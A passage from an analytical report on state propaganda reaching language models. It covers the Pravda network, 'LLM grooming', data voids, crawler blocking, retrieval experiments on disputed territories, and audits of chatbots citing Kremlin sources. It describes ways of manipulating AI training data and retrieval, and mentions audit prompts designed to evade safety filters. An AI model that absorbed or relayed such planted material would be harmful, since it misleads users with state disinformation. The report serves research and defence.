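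Blocking also varies with an outlet's reliability and politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. By political position, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

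There are plenty of exceptions. In Tobitt's article, the large sites that allowed every crawler include Fox News and GB News, but also Politico and The Independent. A server can also block a crawler by refusing its requests, whatever its robots.txt says. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked them. A study based only on robots.txt will therefore somewhat exaggerate the gap between the two groups, though nobody seems to have measured by how much for CCBot.

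Some opt-outs aren't the publisher's decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. On the Czech list, 78% of opt-outs came from a single template from a company that hosts online shops, which opts shops out by default. The setting is a request to developers not to train on the text, and it doesn't block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. The file that the network company Cloudflare offers its customers does block CCBot, and in a random sample of Slovak domains, 46 of the 47 sites using it were missing from Common Crawl's list. Between 0.7% and 3.8% of the listed sites in each country opted out, so ordinary websites are mostly staying, while news publishers are leaving much faster.

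Blocking seems to affect what ends up in training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. They don't claim that blocking caused the fall, but it is an obvious possible cause. They also found no decline in FineWeb's overall educational quality. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports that a small model trained without 1,158 news publishers lost very little general knowledge. Neither result is very reassuring here, because tests of general knowledge hardly measure how a model describes a disputed election.

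These departures help a state that wants influence. When newspapers critical of the state block the crawler, later crawls omit their articles, much as if the state had deleted them, even if it has no power over the publishers.

### Why the count for Chinese is so low

State media account for 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2 when counted by domain, whereas text matching in CulturaX gave 1.64%. The corpora differ, but the gap is mainly due to reprints on other websites. Waight and colleagues found most of their matches outside government and news websites, on pages that WorldStateMedia doesn't count as state media.

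The list of outlets is also short, averaging about seven addresses per country, while Waight and colleagues had thousands for China alone. Outlets based in mainland China have only 419,000 pages across all of FineWeb-2's languages, so they make up at most 0.07% of the Chinese pages. More than half of the 0.2% must therefore come from outlets elsewhere, presumably those in places like Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan and foreign broadcasters with Chinese services.

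A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because only about one in forty of the pages on Waight and colleagues' much longer list of domains matched official text. Domain counts are still useful for comparing languages, but the figures of 1.0% for Russian and 17.8% for Uyghur shouldn't be read as the share of text that a state wrote. Including reprints could raise both figures, though probably by less for Uyghur, which has fewer other websites to reprint state text.

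### Retrieval and disputed territories

A chatbot can also search WorldStateMedia for source material, but its coverage of some subjects is very uneven. For a case study of Russia and Ukraine, Li and colleagues used 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The numbers were much closer in the countries' own languages, at 31,000 and 17,951. The Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it.

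To test whether such text changes models' answers, the researchers used 720 questions about which country a territory belongs to, covering 251 disputed territories. They asked each model in English and in the claimants' languages, and gave it the state-media articles closest to the question. In one arrangement, the articles came only from the country associated with the question's language, so a question in Russian came with articles from Russian outlets. In the other, the articles came from a pool covering all the claimants. The researchers tried both arrangements with the outlets' English articles and with their articles in other languages.

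They measured bias by comparing the answers with Wikipedia. Let *C* be the rate of agreement with Wikipedia when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and *N* the average rate for the other claimants' languages. The bias is

(*C* − *N*) / *N*.

If the answers agree with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% in the other languages, the bias is 100%.

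Retrieving one country's English articles had the largest effect, with bias above 100% for two of the four models. English articles made the answers diverge more than articles in the country's own language did, even when the question wasn't in English. Li and colleagues suspect that state media aimed at foreigners is more polarising and that models adopt a slant more readily from English text, but they didn't separate the two effects. With the pooled articles, every model's answers were more consistent across languages.

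State media also reduced the models' factual accuracy in 8 of 16 settings and improved it in 2, whereas retrieving from Wikipedia improved it in 7 of 8. This comparison favors Wikipedia, because the models' answers were scored against it. For disputed territories, agreement with Wikipedia also isn't quite the same as accuracy.

The experiment shows that retrieved state media can change an answer, but it is weak evidence of how current chatbots behave. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) all date from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better. A library containing only one state's media is an extreme case, since even in Uyghur, state media make up less than a fifth of the pages. Audits of deployed assistants are more realistic because those assistants search the open web.

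Chatbots that search the open web face the same gap as the training data, though. In the survey Tobitt describes, 71% of the leading news sites also blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages for live answers, and the BBC blocked all of them. A chatbot that obeys these blocks can't fetch the BBC's report on a border clash, but it can probably still fetch the version from a controlled outlet on either side.

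## The Pravda network and other sites built for crawlers

State broadcasters like RT write for people, though crawlers also collect their pages. The Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes about 18,000 articles a day and has almost no audience. Several research groups suspect that the articles are meant for machines. There is very good evidence of the network's volume, but the evidence for its motive is much more indirect.

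### From local news portals to 47 languages

VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 websites that run on the same infrastructure. The oldest group, 147 sites dating from 2013 onwards, mostly carries local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. After the 2022 invasion, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine. In June 2023 they launched five more under the name Pravda ("truth"), aimed at Western countries that support Ukraine.

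The sites consist entirely of posts that software copies from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. The software translates the posts where necessary, often badly. One French article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "the Column".

The latest count is in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network. By 28 October 2026, CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages. The first row of the table uses VIGINUM's count for the original five sites, and the other rows are calculated from CheckFirst's totals.

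| Period | Articles | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023, five sites | 152,464 | about 1,700 |
| June 2023 to December 2024, all sites | about 3.0 million | about 5,500 |
| 2025 | 6.8 million | about 18,600 |
| January to October 2026 | 5.2 million | about 17,300 |

The most quoted figure for the network's size, 3.6 million articles in 2024, doesn't fit these totals. It seems to come from an estimate in the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The group counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the result up to all the sites and a full year. The estimate is therefore an annual rate, not a count for 2024. More than half of the articles in the sample came from the Serbian-language site, and without it the same method gives about 2 million.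 The sample also missed the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

By CheckFirst's totals, only about 3 million articles had appeared by the end of 2024, so 3.6 million is too high for 2024 and far too low for 2025. Pulse-Z reports figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that fit CheckFirst's well, with roughly 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

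The network kept operating after it was exposed. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found it expanding within the EU a few weeks after VIGINUM's report. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb, the IT company in occupied Crimea that VIGINUM had linked to the sites, and on its founder. CheckFirst describes the network as still growing. Its cumulative output is growing, but its daily output has been roughly flat since 2025.

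### Few readers, and three possible motives

According to VIGINUM, the five original Pravda sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, or about three visits per new article if they were still publishing at their summer rate. Later sites drew far fewer visits. The American Sunlight Project found that the American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. A month later, the site published more than three times as many articles in two days as it had received visits in all of December. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and its working accounts on X all followed each other.

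The American Sunlight Project considers three possible motives, which can coexist. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that more people come across their material. They may want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes claims more believable. Or they may want to get their text into language models, a tactic the group named LLM grooming. The group compares LLM grooming with search engine optimisation, which is used to make websites rank higher, but says LLM grooming differs in its malign intent.

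The group's main reason for suspecting grooming is that the sites are so hard for people to use. They have no search function, photos and text overlap, and scrolling sometimes fails. RT's website has none of these problems, and Russian propagandists have spent a lot of money to reach Americans through popular commentators. If the network's operators wanted human readers, they would presumably have fixed the scrolling within two years. The group also points to the mass copying, the network's efforts to rank well in search engines, and its start in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

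The timing is the weakest of these arguments. The operators registered the first Pravda domain in February 2023, but the older sites VIGINUM identified were already copying the same kinds of sources, some of them for years before ChatGPT existed. So the method wasn't invented for language models, although its extension to dozens of languages could have been meant for them. Search ranking is also ambiguous evidence, because both people and chatbots use search engines.

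The sites' poor design is better evidence that they were built for crawlers, but a cheap operation might neglect its readers for other reasons. Once software does the copying, another article costs almost nothing, and a contractor may only need a high article count to show a client. Copying is also an odd way to influence training data. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged that it didn't know whether developers remove duplicates, but public training-data pipelines do, and they would reduce many copies of one English article to one or a few. Translations would remain, and a chatbot that searches the web could still find any of the copies, so retrieval seems a more plausible target than training.

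The American Sunlight Project wrote only that the Pravda network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. DFRLab later judged that this was "almost certainly" its purpose, which goes further than the published evidence supports. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time, though other researchers dispute this. Even if the finding is right, it wouldn't prove that the network was built to influence chatbots, because they could have picked up its claims without anyone intending it.

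### Links from Wikipedia and X

Even a site without readers can spread its claims if other websites cite it. In DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, researchers from DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to the wider network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Most of the links were in the Russian edition (922) and the Ukrainian edition (580), while the English edition had 133. Most of the links overall pointed to an older site with news about Crimea, not to the Pravda sites.

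DFRLab describes some of this as strategic, but a count of links can't show who added them. VIGINUM found one case that looks more deliberate, in which a user added two Pravda articles to a French Wikipedia page on a naval operation in the Red Sea the day after the page appeared. But many editors probably needed a source for a local event. The Ukrainian pages with links include detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which a Kremlin operation would be unlikely to want to publicise.

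The researchers also found 153 references to the network in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts. Most of these notes cited the sites to debunk them. Counting all links to the network therefore exaggerates its success, because the total includes rebuttals as well as endorsements.

### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

DFRLab's audit, published in April 2026, is the best evidence so far on whether the network's text could reach training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl's archive for the English-language Pravda site and found 37 pages up to November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

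Some of that rise may be due to the network having moved its sites to a new domain by mid-2024. DFRLab's chart covers only the new domain, so the 37 may leave out pages that Common Crawl had stored from the old one. DFRLab attributes the rise partly to the site's settings for guiding crawlers, but these are common on news sites and so aren't much evidence of intent.

Even after a thousandfold increase, 40,000 pages is a small number. If all of them were in a single monthly crawl, they would make up 0.002% of its roughly 2 billion pages. They are also less than 2% of the 2.4 million articles that CheckFirst had counted on the English site by October 2026, so crawlers have evidently missed most of the articles.

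Li and colleagues found 8.3 million English pages from ordinary Russian state-controlled outlets in FineWeb, about 200 times as many as from the Pravda network. Their count covers more than a decade, though, and includes repeated crawls of the same page. RT is probably a bigger concern than Pravda as a source of Russian state text in English training data.

The effect on narrow subjects could be larger than these overall shares suggest, as with Ruwiki's edits and China's scripted news. If the network repeats a rumour about a Ukrainian general that no other site mentions, a few dozen pages could be everything a corpus contains on it. DFRLab didn't sort the 40,000 pages by subject or count pages in other languages, where it expects a greater imbalance. The site aimed at Estonia published 151 articles in the American Sunlight Project's 48-hour sample, or about 27,000 a year at that rate. Almost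 the same number of state-media pages makes up 17.8% of FineWeb-2's Uyghur text, so a site of that size could matter in a very small language if crawlers stored most of it.

The table sets DFRLab's archive searches beside the results of its memorisation probes on Llama 3.1 405B Base.

| Text | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No useful test, because most of the text is newer than the model |
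| RT article on biolabs, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| RRN, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge news pages | No article text in the pages checked | Not reproduced |
| Press release from a Chinese state broadcaster, 2023 | Stored with its text | Completed almost word for word |

The RT article promoted a false Kremlin story about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers. Its own site is RRN, originally short for Reliable Russian News. According to The Insider, its backers include the state arms company Rostec and possibly the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and it had promoted some of the Portal Kombat sites.

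The contrast between RT and RRN may arise because the RT figure counts copies of one article, while the RRN figure counts pages from a whole site. If Common Crawl stored each RRN article only once or twice, Llama had little chance to memorise any of them. Other websites may also have reprinted the RT article, which would have given Llama copies beyond those on RT's own site. Meta may also have filtered out RRN. DFRLab's results can't distinguish these explanations.

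Glassbridge, the network of Chinese public relations firms, loads its news text by script, which explains why Common Crawl's copies of the news pages are empty. But its sites also carry paid press releases, and Common Crawl stored the text of those. Llama completed one of them almost word for word, a release from the state broadcaster CGTN advertising a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. CGTN also distributed the release through PR Newswire, a large commercial service whose releases many websites republish, so Llama may have learned it elsewhere.

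### Has training data "already been compromised"?

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is correct if it means only that a major model has learned some state propaganda. The RT completion shows this for Llama, and Waight and colleagues showed it for Chinese official text in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But RT is a broadcaster with real readers, and Llama would probably have learned from it even if nobody in Moscow had thought about language models.

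The conclusion is much less convincing for sites built for crawlers. The audit found Pravda pages in an archive, but no evidence that any model had trained on them or changed its answers because of them. DFRLab acknowledges that developers filter Common Crawl before using it and that Llama is too old for a proper test. It still predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers about Russian foreign policy, but it has no experiment showing what 40,000 such pages do. It cites the finding that 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model, but those documents taught models to react to a trigger phrase, which is different from changing their answers about a war.

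Olmo 3's web pages stop at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had stored very little from the English site's current domain. Models with later cut-offs, or whose developers run their own crawlers, could have learned more. The next step is to look for the 40,000 pages in filtered corpora like FineWeb, and then to repeat the completion test on a base model trained on text from 2025.

### Storm-1516 and the leaked instructions

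The Pravda network copies existing material, whereas Storm-1516, another pro-Russian operation, publishes invented or slanted stories, largely through a network of fake news sites called CopyCop. The security company Recorded Future (2025) attributes part of CopyCop to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, and reports that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for language models that CopyCop ran on its own servers.

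In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct how the operation produced its articles. They compared 2,646 French articles collected from 84 sites that posed as news outlets with 2,385 articles from the same period by journalists.

The best evidence that the sites used a language model was text the operators had forgotten to delete. On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article contained traces of a model's instructions. In 81 articles, the model introduced itself as something like an expert with 30 years of experience. Another 42 had stray English, and 115 had comments from the model about its task. One article about Jeffrey Epstein contained a complete checklist of the model's reported compliance with ten instructions, including rewriting the source in French, removing any mention of other media, condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents, and speaking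 well of Putin. The researchers used another language model to find the traces and didn't check the results against human labels. The counts are therefore approximate, but the checklist leaves little doubt that a model produced the Epstein article.

The corpus as a whole fits the checklist. About 11% of sentences in the propaganda articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in the journalists' articles, as one would expect if the model had to remove other media. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the journalists'.

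When language models are asked to rewrite a text, they tend to change machine-written text less than human text. Icard and colleagues used this tendency to investigate which model wrote the articles. They had seven models rewrite the propaganda and the journalism, and measured the changes by edit distance relative to length. Recorded Future had named three models based on Meta's Llama 3 as the likely sources, and all three changed the propaganda less than the journalism. But so did two of the four comparison models, Mistral and the Mistral-based Zephyr, and Mistral showed the largest difference of all seven. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the journalism, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

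Icard and colleagues take this as support for the view that Llama 3 was involved, and as a hint that Mistral was too. The support is weak because the largest effect came from a model that nobody had suspected. The two sets of articles differ in style and subject as well as authorship, which could affect how much a model rewrites them. The test adds a little to the evidence that a language model wrote the articles, but it does little to show which one.

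None of this shows that machines were the intended readers. A site that imitates a French newspaper is presumably meant to fool French people. But at a conference in Moscow, Dougan said that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI", according to The Decoder. The remark is evidence about his own ambitions, but it doesn't establish the purpose of the Pravda network, which other people appear to run.

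### Plans and contracts that name chatbots

Internal documents are much better evidence of intent than a website's design. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. The files cover a plan called Project 2026 to build news outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites resembling Wikipedia, and to influence chatbots as well as people.

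The company seems to have built something much smaller. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, at least three reference sites for Armenia went online before the hosting company blocked them. A German project was supposed to have about 200,000 pages. The files make it more believable that other Russian operators aim to influence chatbots, but the files concern a different organisation from the one behind Pravda.

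The clearest public statement of such an aim is in a contract on behalf of Israel, which is public because American law requires firms that work for foreign governments to disclose their contracts. In August 2025, Israel's foreign ministry hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, through the advertising company Havas. Responsible Statecraft reported that the $6 million contract provided for websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", and the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* quotes the same clause from the filing. Parscale confirmed to the Examiner that he was trying to influence chatbots and search results, and defended this as correcting false claims spread by Iran.

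Chatbots were only part of the job. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists at least 100 videos, graphics and other items a month, with 5,000 variants, mostly for young people on social media. Sludge (2026) reports that the contract grew to $9 million in December 2025.

A newer filing by Clock Tower X (2026), dated 7 June, does not mention chatbots. It describes the work as a national campaign against antisemitism and lists $4.5 million a month for digital advertising from April to October. The filing updates the existing agreement, so it is unclear whether the clause on chatbots still applies. The wider effort may have continued in other forms. In August, *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reported on an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to pick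 up.

Unlike the Pravda network, Clock Tower X has an explicit aim and has produced little text. The Washington Examiner found 11 websites, all carrying a notice that the firm runs them for Israel, with hundreds of pages of articles about the war with Iran. That is too little text to count as flooding. Its reporters also tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites and failed. They didn't test this systematically, and they looked only for citations, so they couldn't have detected anything the models had learned from the sites in training.

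## The dispute over how often chatbots repeat Kremlin sources

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. That October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) described a similar test of four chatbots in which only 5% of answers supported a false claim. Later that month the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation in which 18% of answers cited sources tied to the Russian state.

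Two larger audits followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under American and EU sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the organisation in 2021. Nilsson-Julien reported the results for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. On his site, *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller, who co-wrote the audit, puts the total at 3,000 answers. In November, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga published by far the largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), which analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

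| Audit | Systems | Questions | Languages | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 15 false claims | English | Answers repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | 13 questions, 416 answers | English | Answers supporting a false claim | 5% |
| | | | | Answers citing Pravda sites | 8% |
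| ISD, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 15 questions, 300 answers | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 50 claims, about 3,000 answers | English, French, German | Answers endorsing the claims or treating them as legitimate | 16.6% |
| StratCom, November 2026 | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Election questions, 18,263 answers | Russian | Answers citing hostile-state sources | 34.6% |
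| | | | English | | 9.8% |
| | | | Latvian | | 4.0% |

No two of these audits counted the same thing in the same way, so a low figure in one doesn't refute a high figure in another.

### Citing, repeating and debunking

A chatbot can cite a propaganda site to reject its claims. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers linked to Pravda sites, but only four used the links to support a false claim. The rate is therefore 8% if every answer with a Pravda link counts, or 1% if only those four do. About a third of the other 30 answers presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one told the user that a Pravda site was a source of disinformation.

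A chatbot can also repeat a false claim without citing a suspicious source. Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda links in this test, but Gemini produced two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim. ISD's audit counted only citations, and Gemini looked best in it partly because it didn't always link to its sources. Ranking chatbots by their citations can therefore be nearly useless for comparing their accuracy.

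Reposted articles also make it harder to count how often chatbots cite Kremlin sources. ISD found that ChatGPT had cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes in reply to Italian, Spanish and German questions, but the link went to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. An auditor who checks citations against a list of Russian domains would miss this, just as domain counts of training corpora miss reprints.

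The failure rate in the Demos audit depends on how one classifies a large middle group of answers. About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way, and 16.6% endorsed it or treated it as a legitimate part of a debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source. Counting those as failures too raises the rate from 16.6% to 47.5%.

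In one of the serious failures, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation's article as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to its front-line warehouses and to shops. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model, which it had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise said that the test used its raw model rather than its finished product. Both replies are reasonable, so the Demos figure is a poor estimate of what ordinary users of these companies' chatbots see.

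### How the question changes the answer

ISD's audit is the most informative about wording, because ISD asked about each of five topics in three ways. On war crimes, the neutral question was whether anyone was committing them in Ukraine. The biased question was why NATO hadn't condemned Ukraine's war crimes. The question ISD calls malicious came from a supposed journalist who wanted a list of war crimes by Ukrainians. Across all topics, the share of answers with Russian state-attributed sources was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The headline figure of 18% is the average of the three, so ISD could have got 11% or 24% by choosing a different mix of questions.

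Reporters Without Borders went further in September 2026 and asked six chatbots directly for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. Three supplied full summaries with links and quotations, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This is a good test of whether chatbots enforce the sanctions, but it doesn't show how often users come across these outlets without asking for them.

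Demos has drawn similar criticism. *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing blog post by flyingpenguin, reduces Demos's finding to the observation that chatbots go along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six. That is a fair description of the number, but it is still worth knowing because people who have just seen a lurid rumour on social media may well ask a chatbot about it.

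Wording probably also explains much of the gap between NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. They complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. An article in Lawfare describes NewsGuard's approach more favourably, saying that journalists ask questions in the role of, for example, a voter or a worried parent. It also reports that an earlier NewsGuard audit, in July 2024, found a repetition rate of 31.75% for stories from Storm-1516.

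The disagreement can be partly checked because Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report. Those five account for 160 of the 416 answers. Only 21 answers in the whole study supported a false claim, so even if all 21 had come from NewsGuard's questions, the rate for those questions would be 13%. The obscurity of NewsGuard's claims is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Alyukov and colleagues asked plainly, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and required a yes or no. A chatbot asked *why* Zelensky banned it has to contradict the user to answer correctly, which is harder. The two studies also used different sets of chatbots and may have coded borderline answers differently.

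The 5% is not a solid estimate either, and Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary. They asked each of the four chatbots the same 13 questions eight times. Three of the chatbots gave nearly the same verdict every time they were asked a given question, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. Another set of 13 questions could easily have produced a rate of 2% or 15%.

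Chatbots may also have improved since then. In August 2026 NPR and two NewsGuard researchers, one of whom had co-written the 2025 report, asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", but that some of the AI summaries search engines put above their results warranted more caution.

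### Latvia's election in three languages

Unlike the other audits, StratCom's examined what assistants tell people about an actual election in Latvia, which has a large Russian-speaking minority. There was much concern about Russian interference before the vote on 3 October 2026. The European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026) presents the election as part of a battle against Russian digital warfare.

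Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that Russian answers cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state almost nine times as often as Latvian answers did, and three and a half times as often as English ones. The four assistants also differed substantially. The audit helpfully reports each language separately, since a single figure for all languages would mostly reflect how many of the questions were in Russian.

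The answers were generally factual, so the 34.6% is not an error rate. The sources were mainly Russian state media and institutions that operate openly, and an assistant does nothing wrong by citing a Russian ministry for the ministry's own position. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues fault the assistants for rarely telling readers which sources were tied to a state. A voter could follow a link under an accurate answer to a propaganda outlet without warning.

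The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the hostile-state citations. If each affected answer had exactly one hostile-state citation, about one Russian answer in 300 would link to the network. ISD's result was similar, with only two Pravda links in its whole audit. These are very few citations for a network that publishes about 18,000 articles a day.

State media domains account for about 1% of the Russian pages in the FineWeb-2 training corpus, yet more than a third of the Russian answers cited a hostile-state source. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an answer usually cites several pages, the questions were about politics, and StratCom's category also includes institutions. Still, a search engine picks a handful of pages out of millions, so an outlet with a small share of the text can have a large share of the top results.

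### Was anyone trying to influence the vote?

Citations of hostile-state sources didn't increase before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues infer that the differences come mainly from how assistants retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference. The lack of an increase is evidence against a last-minute campaign, but it is little evidence about a permanent one, because the Pravda network publishes at a steady rate and any effect it had would be steady too.

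Latvia may also have been the wrong place to look for a surge. Jānis Sārts, who heads StratCom, said in December that the country was no longer Russia's top priority for information operations, because targeting larger allies has a greater effect, according to Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026). An audit of a German or French election could produce different results.

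The comparison with Sweden is better evidence. Around the Swedish election of 2026, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, about 60% of the Latvian rate. A campaign aimed at Latvian voters would be unlikely to produce so high a rate in answers about Sweden, which suggests that most of the problem arises whenever someone asks in Russian. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the two countries to Latvia's Russian-language media, which reflect Russia's long efforts to influence Russian speakers abroad. These answers therefore do reflect state influence, but much of that influence long predates the election.

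Search engines showed the same pattern before AI assistants were common. *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) counted how many search results about the supposed American biolabs in Ukraine came from Kremlin-sponsored sources.

| Search engine | Russian query | Ukrainian query |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex | 89.5% | 38.4% |
| Bing | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| Google | 42.9% | 1.5% |

The percentages come from a single topic that Russian media had promoted heavily, so they are not typical of all searches. But an assistant that relies on results like these will reproduce their slant even if its developer has done nothing to favour Russian sources.

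ISD concluded that language made little difference, with 9 to 12 of 60 answers affected in each language. This doesn't contradict StratCom's finding, because ISD didn't test Russian, and the five languages it did test all have large independent media.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the cases in which chatbots do cite Pravda sites to data voids rather than LLM grooming. A data void is a topic with little or no coverage from reliable sources, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019, and it also applies to any chatbot that searches the web.

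In a 2025 test, Nordic fact-checkers asked Microsoft's Copilot in Danish whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot said yes, and its only source was the Danish Pravda site, according to Defence24's *Have Russian disinformation methods in the Nordic region changed*. The story of a dead Danish F-16 pilot was false. Until a fact-checker takes up a rumour like this, the only pages about it are the ones that spread it, because newspapers don't normally report that someone has not died.

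A void can also be temporary, because for the first hours or days after a false accusation appears, a search finds it more easily than the correction. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

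Alyukov and colleagues compared their three kinds of question to see whether voids explain the Pravda citations. General questions were about stories that journalists have debunked many times, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Specific questions used details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

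| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| General | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| From NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Specific | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had succeeded, chatbots would have cited Kremlin sources on all kinds of questions, whereas information gaps would lead them to do so only on obscure ones. They conclude that the citations result from information gaps, not manipulation.

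The table supports the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. A void explains why a chatbot used a Pravda page, but not why the page existed. The Pravda network published a Danish article about the dead pilot because it translates nearly everything its sources post. Alyukov and colleagues consider whether the network exploits voids on purpose, and they reject the idea because the network copies popular stories as readily as obscure ones. But a network that publishes this much will fill some voids without looking for them, especially in languages with few other news sites.

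So flooding and data voids are compatible, and a state can cause both. Censorship creates a void when it removes independent accounts of an event, and publishers who block crawlers can widen it. A modest amount of official text is then enough to fill the void. The GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics chosen because they were voids, and reported rates of about 70%.

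Alyukov and colleagues are clearly right about the practical risk from the Pravda network. A chatbot presents one of the network's false claims to a user as fact only if the question is narrow, other coverage is thin, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. That combination is rare in English but probably less rare in Danish or Latvian, which they didn't test.

### Obscure topics or well-documented ones?

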